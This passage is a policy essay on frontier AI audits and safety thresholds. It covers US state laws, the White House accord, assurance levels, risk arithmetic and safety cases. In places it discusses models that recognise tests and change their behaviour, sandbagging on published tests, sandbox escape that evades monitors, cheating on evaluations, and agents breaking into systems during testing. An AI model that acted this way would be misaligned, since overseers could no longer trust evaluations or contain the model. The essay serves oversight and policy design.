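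Audits of this kind could therefore encourage vague promises. If a company commits to a number and misses it, its auditor has to report the deviation, but a company that promised only to "consider" further steps is much harder to catch. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such wording before any American law required an audit. Illinois could reduce the problem by requiring measurable tiers, as the European Code does.

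### California approves the judges

California considered having the state write the criteria. An earlier version of its bill SB 813, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a commission to publish minimum requirements for complying with state law and a second set of standards for systems that go well beyond the minimum. The second set would have included whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose and the harm it could do. "Appropriate" is open-ended too, but the commission would have had to turn it into standards auditors could apply.

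The final law, signed in September 2026, omits the commission and its standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they are competent and independent, and must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they will use. The state will therefore assess these organisations but leave most of the technical criteria to them.

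Unlike the Illinois auditor, a designated organisation is supposed to be able to judge risk itself. It could test the model from the virology example in its own way and conclude that 53% is too high. Another organisation could use a different test and find the same model acceptable, and both could keep their designations. The law doesn't require developers to hire either one, and a developer that does can choose whichever it expects to be more lenient. The one incentive the law offers is that an audit that followed a standard identified under it counts as relevant evidence, though not conclusive proof, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

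California's governor signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day, CIO Dive reports. It regulates who may audit AI systems. According to CalMatters' summary, the June version would open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, let people report misconduct by registered auditors, and ban unregistered ones from selling the audits the bill covers. Registration can remove dishonest or incompetent auditors, but it will not give the remaining auditors a shared pass mark.

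### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent board committee oversee the process.

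According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls are functioning as intended. The accord sets no common test method, and "as intended" means as the company intended. If a company designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a dangerous virus, and it does, the filter is functioning as intended even if 90% is not enough.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have "minimum internal standards" for its controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could start a month before the standards exist. She might use that month to point out gaps, but she would then audit standards she had helped to write.

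| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | What the outsider examines | What happens if the outsider objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | The provider | The AI Office can examine the criteria, the reasons and the model | The Commission can order changes or a withdrawal |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | The model's abilities and behaviour | The developer decides |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on topics listed in the law | Compliance and internal controls | The state can seek penalties for violations |
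| California SB 813 | The verification organisation, for its own assessments | The model's risks | The developer decides |
| White House accord | The company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The board committee is supposed to ensure a remedy |

### Letting evaluators disagree in public

In a June 2026 framework quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic calls for a law requiring developers of advanced models to work with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and form her own view of the risks. She would then publish a review stating whether she disagreed with the developer's conclusions, including its overall estimate of each risk.

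That would be a judgement of safety that the public could read. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that the authorities should follow the FAA's example and block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet "high standards of safety". The passages quoted by the committee don't define those standards. In 2024, Anthropic had written that working out what standards to test AI systems against would take years of trial and error.

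An outside evaluator's published disagreement could work much like the public reports of the NRC's advisory committee on reactors. It would be most useful if the evaluator wrote down beforehand what would make her disagree.

### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance, so that people who read an audit can tell how much to rely on it:

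| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
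| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

The paper stresses that these costs are very uncertain. According to the paper, only the first level was achievable in January 2026. It projected that the second would become possible by mid-2026 with enough investment, and the other two in 2027 at the earliest. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

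Higher levels extend the audit from one model to the whole company, because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the risk. She might find the public version safe while the company's own staff use a version with fewer safeguards and access to more tools. Or the company might loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a month after she tests it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change.

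These levels measure confidence in a conclusion, not how demanding the criterion is. American nuclear law makes the same distinction, using "reasonable assurance" for the confidence and "adequate protection" for the criterion. A level 4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that a company had kept a promise that was far too weak. The proposal partly deals with this by having auditors compare the company with regulations and best practice as well as its own policies, and letting them choose their own metrics. The auditor again has to rely on her own judgement where the regulations give no limit and best practice is still forming.

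### Who can judge, and who pays them

The Code accepts a relevant PhD or three years of directly relevant work as evidence that an evaluator is qualified. Three years of testing models can teach an evaluator how to draw out their abilities, because she finds out at once whether a better prompt raises the score, but it can't teach her how high a virology score has to be before somebody uses a model to start an epidemic. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, her judgement, like that of the developer's own experts, deserves trust on how to draw out a model's abilities and much less on which scores are dangerous.

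People with even the first kind of skill are scarce, and many of them learned it at the companies they would review. In 2025, the Code's drafters recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff and that the Commission copy the UK institute. The institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering salaries that were unusually high for government. Hiring former employees narrows the gap in expertise between reviewers and developers, but these hires may share the developers' assumptions or want to return to work for them.

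Auditors have few potential clients, which is a greater obstacle to outside review than the cost of an audit. The drafters assumed that the Code's safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. An auditor with four equally large clients loses a quarter of her income if one leaves, and she can't easily find another. The cost is less of a problem because even for the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit requirement, a $1 million level 2 audit would take at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

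California forbids designated organisations to accept payment that depends on the result, but lets developers pay them. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, though it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a friendlier organisation the following year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to discourage this, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit body to audit the auditors against government-approved standards. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for groups that could gain from more auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research, but the proposals would restrict those groups too.

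Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary customers have, and that those with more usually worked under confidential contracts. Developers could influence when a test took place, what it covered and whether the results were published. Under the Code, if evaluators study models already on sale and follow its rules on responsible conduct, the provider can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

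Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a long period, would see much more. OpenAI's access agreement with METR and three other groups is a step toward this. Such evaluators could check a model during training, when the company can still easily change its plans, and could notice if staff ignored a warning. But they would work every day with the people they assess, as NHBC's reviewers did with the makers of cladding, and could lose their access if the company ended the agreement. A law could protect that access, and fixed terms would let new evaluators take over before the previous ones became too close to the company.

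## Whether AI pass thresholds should be written now

An evaluator who works inside an AI company for years can still give only her own opinion on whether its models are safe enough, because no law or standard sets a pass mark. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports part of the reason, which is that OpenAI had paused training of its best models, to its own disadvantage, without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable standards. Shared limits would remove that disadvantage for careful companies, although OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them.

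The case for writing thresholds now needs four claims to be true:

1. A threshold fixed in advance stops people from moving the bar once they have seen the result.
2. Today's tests measure the danger well enough for a number to mean something.
3. The number will stay valid long enough to repay the work of setting it.
4. Developers will not train their models towards it.

How well these claims hold up depends on what the number measures.

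### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Compute is easy to measure, but it predicts danger poorly, and less well as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, so an equally dangerous model would fall below the threshold.

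A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as finding mistakes in virology experiments. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that companies use capability as a proxy for risk. A high score suggests that harm is possible, but it does not measure how many people would try to cause harm or what would stop them.

A risk threshold limits the expected harm itself, usually as probability times severity. Suppose a regulator accepts a model if biological attacks made possible by it would kill at most 100 people a year on average. Each year, 20 groups try to make a weapon and would fail without help. One in ten gets past the model's safeguards. The model's advice then turns failure into success with a probability of 1 in 2,000, and a successful attack kills 50,000 people:

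20 × 0.1 × (1 / 2,000) × 50,000 = 50 deaths a year

The model passes. But nobody has seen enough attacks to know that the probability is 1 in 2,000, and the verdict changes if it is more than twice as high:

| Chance that the model's advice turns failure into success | Expected deaths a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | Accept |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | Accept |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Accept, at the limit |
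| 1 in 200 | 500 | Reject |

Suppose three experts estimate the risk at 1 in 20,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, and the regulator finds them equally credible. The model passes on the middle estimate but fails on the average, which gives 185 deaths. Almost all of those deaths come from the most pessimistic expert's estimate, so the verdict depends on whether the regulator believes that expert.

The regulator must also decide how to combine different risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often include no method for combining them. A model that reaches half the limit for each of four risks would pass every check, although its total is twice the limit.

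### The Oxford survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative and its partners. It covers all three kinds of threshold. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. About a fifth of those who named their sector worked for companies. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

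| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out release | 0.00 |
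| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, and that different thresholds should serve different purposes. They disagreed most about using training compute to select models for further scrutiny, which company respondents slightly opposed (−0.17) and other respondents favoured (0.79). Company respondents also worried less about the limits of current evaluations (0.67 against 1.46), yet were less keen to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

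Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. The survey therefore shows what kind of threshold these experts would prefer, but not whether they wanted regulators to write pass marks. The answers also predate most of the models discussed here.

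### Keeping the bar still

One objection to the first claim is that whoever writes a threshold can rewrite it. OpenAI says it will update its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its processes and the law change. Anthropic has already reworded its threshold for new biological weapons.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a rewrite leaves a record, and that a company can't rewrite a number somebody else has set. The FAA, for example, decides how often a catastrophic aircraft failure may occur, and manufacturers have to meet that figure. AI may get something weaker. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. No single company could lower that body's limits, but all three might find it convenient to lower them together.

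An absolute threshold would also prevent the gradual drift seen in chains of medical devices. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers measure the extra risk of a new model against different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. The same drift can occur in AI models if the baseline rises with every release.

A pass threshold must fix more than a number, because the same test runs can meet or miss a limit depending on how evaluators count cheating, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The rule must also settle how to count cheating, which tasks to use, how much time and how many attempts to allow, and how to treat refusals. This takes much more work than choosing a number, but evaluators can do it before they see any results. If they do, a threshold set by outsiders would keep the standard from shifting.

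### Whether a score measures danger

The claim about measurement is the weakest part of the argument. In the biological example, a test can help estimate only how much the model's advice contributes, and only indirectly. It can't help estimate how many groups will try. Respondents to the Oxford survey agreed that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21), and that people lack reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23).

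*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) found that European and American authorities have so far required or recommended evaluation without defining how much is sufficient. The paper explains that the subject is so technical and changes so fast that detailed rules would soon be obsolete.

The best reply is that leaving out the number doesn't remove the uncertainty. A reviewer who approves the biological model without a written threshold still assumes that its advice rarely helps someone succeed who would otherwise fail, but nobody else can see or challenge that assumption. A written threshold would expose it, and a safety margin could allow for error. Ziosi and colleagues criticise companies for often leaving out such a margin.

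The reply is right about openness, but a safety margin doesn't fix the problem with a numerical limit. If the experts' estimates can be ten times too low, a cautious regulator would cut the limit from 100 expected deaths to 10. The model estimated at 50 deaths would then fail, as would most models that nobody can prove harmless. The choice of margin would matter more than anything the evaluators had measured.

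The objection is less serious when evaluators can test the harmful act itself. GPT-6 Astra broke into a real browser in OpenAI's laboratory, so evaluators didn't have to infer that ability from its answers to test questions. A regulator could already write a meaningful threshold for it, such as breaking into the current release of a major browser within 48 hours without human help. No ethical experiment would provide similar evidence for biological weapons.

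### How long a number would last

El Filali and Bedar write that benchmarks used to last for years and now last for months. They cite the researcher Ofir Press, who thinks a good benchmark should be hard enough that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems published by the research group Epoch AI, met that condition in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set by September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

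If a regulator had begun drafting a threshold on this test in July 2025 and taken nine months to consult on it, only five months would have remained before the best model solved almost all of the test. Few models would have come up for review in that time, so by Kaplow's reasoning the threshold would probably not have been worth the cost of drafting.

A threshold can still be valid after models saturate the test, just as a speed limit of 100 km/h remains valid when every new car can do 200. If a score of 50% marks the point where a model needs strong safeguards, a rule requiring them above that score is still right for a model that scores 97%. The threshold becomes wrong only if the link between score and danger changes, for instance because the questions leak into training data or software makers fix the flaws that models exploit. But if the rule bans release above 50%, every new model will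 eventually fail, and the regulator will face heavy pressure to raise the limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, a measure that might last longer. It describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a lower value means better predictions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability its models typically give the correct token rose from about 37% to about 45%. The same scale has therefore covered several generations of models.

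Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people can monitor AI better. But he has not set a first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

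Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, which also makes any limit hard to interpret. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.78 has closed a tenth of the remaining gap if the minimum is 0.60, but two-fifths if the minimum is 0.75.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it much better than compute, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. That seems fair, though perplexity could show that models are approaching unfamiliar levels of capability without showing whether a particular model is safe.

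### Training towards the threshold

Survey respondents also expected thresholds to suffer from Goodhart's Law (1.20), the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. A developer can train a model with slightly less compute than the limit, or teach a model to fail a published test of dangerous knowledge without removing the knowledge.

Regulators can publish the threshold and keep the questions secret. Suppose a model answers 20% of 200 published questions correctly but 60% of 50 hidden questions of the same kind and difficulty. If its true ability were 20%, it would get about 10 of the hidden questions right and would almost never get 30 by chance. The developer has probably trained it to answer the published questions wrongly, so regulators should use the hidden score.

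Secrecy doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI wants its training teams to look for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, but an AI model might learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Evaluators therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, which a threshold tied to one test would leave out.

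Training towards a threshold can be useful when the threshold describes the behaviour people want. If a model must refuse 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, including new ones, a developer that trains it to do so has probably made it safer. Training towards a threshold is most dangerous when the developer benefits from a low score, as with tests of dangerous abilities.

### Fixing less than the verdict

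A score that is too unreliable to justify accepting a model may still be good enough to start a review. Several proposals use this idea or otherwise leave the verdict open:

| Proposal | What the rule fixes in advance | What reviewers still decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review trigger | The score that starts a deeper review | Whether the model is acceptable | People may treat a low score as clearance |
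| Provisional threshold | A pass mark with an expiry date | Whether to renew or change it | Frequent redrafting |
| Fixed procedure | The tests, timing and reporting | What the results mean | Opposite verdicts on the same results |
| Safety case | The questions the developer must answer | Whether the argument is convincing | Persuasive writing can hide weak evidence |

A weak test is more useful as a trigger for deeper review than as a pass mark. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the test gives a high score to half of the dangerous models and 30% of the others. Used as a pass mark, it accepts 10 dangerous models and rejects 24 harmless ones. Used as a trigger, it sends all 34 high scorers to a deeper review, which can clear the harmless ones, while the other 66 still get an ordinary review. If the ordinary review catches six of the ten dangerous models among those 66, four get through,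 plus any that the deeper review misses, compared with ten under the pass mark.

The survey's respondents strongly supported using risk thresholds to prompt further scrutiny, but were divided or undecided about an automatic ban. The EU's compute threshold is already a kind of trigger, since it determines which models face extra duties, not whether they are safe. However, a trigger is useful only if the regulator has enough skilled reviewers to examine the models it flags.

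A provisional threshold would settle verdicts for a limited time. With the costs in the earlier break-even example, a threshold that lasts a year needs ten cases to recover the cost of the first draft. If each renewal costs half as much, five cases a year are enough after that. The regulator should decide in advance what happens if the threshold expires without renewal. Developers benefit from delaying a replacement if no limit applies in the meantime, but they have a reason to help write one if every model then needs a full review.

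Regulators could prescribe a fixed procedure without choosing a number. The EU Code comes close to this, because it prescribes many steps but lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some developers treat a capability threshold as a reason not to release a model, and others as a signal to add safeguards. The same score can therefore lead to different decisions at two companies that both follow the procedure. But if all developers ran the same tests in the same way, regulators would at least get the comparable results they need to set a sensible number later.

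### Safety cases before training continues

Safety cases leave even more of the argument to the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes them as a way for companies to explain why a model is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Safety during development matters because a model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

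In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

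According to 卜's report, the documentation covers three protections: training that discourages bad behaviour, a sandbox that isolates the model, and monitoring. A colleague who did not write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

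Suppose a safety case estimates a 10% chance that the model will try to escape, a 5% chance that the sandbox will then fail and a 10% chance that the monitors will miss it. If these failures are independent, the risk of an undetected escape is:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

But a model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at evading monitors. If the monitors miss 60% of successful escapes, the risk is 0.3%, six times as high. A good dissent report would question the assumption that the sandbox and the monitors fail independently. The leaders would still have to decide whether 0.3% is acceptable, and 卜 reports no figure that would settle it.

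OpenAI combines this open verdict with a fixed rule. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically. The rule works without anyone knowing how dangerous the model is, even at night, when staff may be reluctant to wake the chief scientist. It is also easy to audit, since an outsider needs only the times of the alert and the response.

By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. But the people who can veto a model's progress still work for the company, and a flawed safety case can win approval, as the Nimrod aircraft's did. OpenAI's plan gives auditors access to check whether the arguments are valid, which would help if the auditors can publish their objections.

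### From principles to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend changing the form of regulation as knowledge grows. At first, a regulator would mandate broad principles, closely supervise how developers follow them and quickly build its own expertise. It would probably write more specific rules later. They assume that the risks are still poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. The right degree of detail can also vary from one requirement to another.

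Close supervision is the expensive part of this plan, and a government that adopts the principles without hiring supervisors leaves developers to judge themselves. Nothing forces the regulator to write rules later, either, and companies used to their discretion may resist them. One solution is for the regulator to state early what would prompt a rule. For example, it could promise to set a virology threshold once two independent laboratories get similar scores for the same models and those scores predict how much the models help supervised novices with harmless laboratory work.

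Regulators can write some rules before the science improves. A regulator could already require a company to report within five days that a model has exceeded one of the company's own capability thresholds. Respondents to the Oxford survey supported notifying an independent public body in that situation (1.16) more strongly than using these thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50). This notice would let the regulator question the company's response while there was still time to change it.
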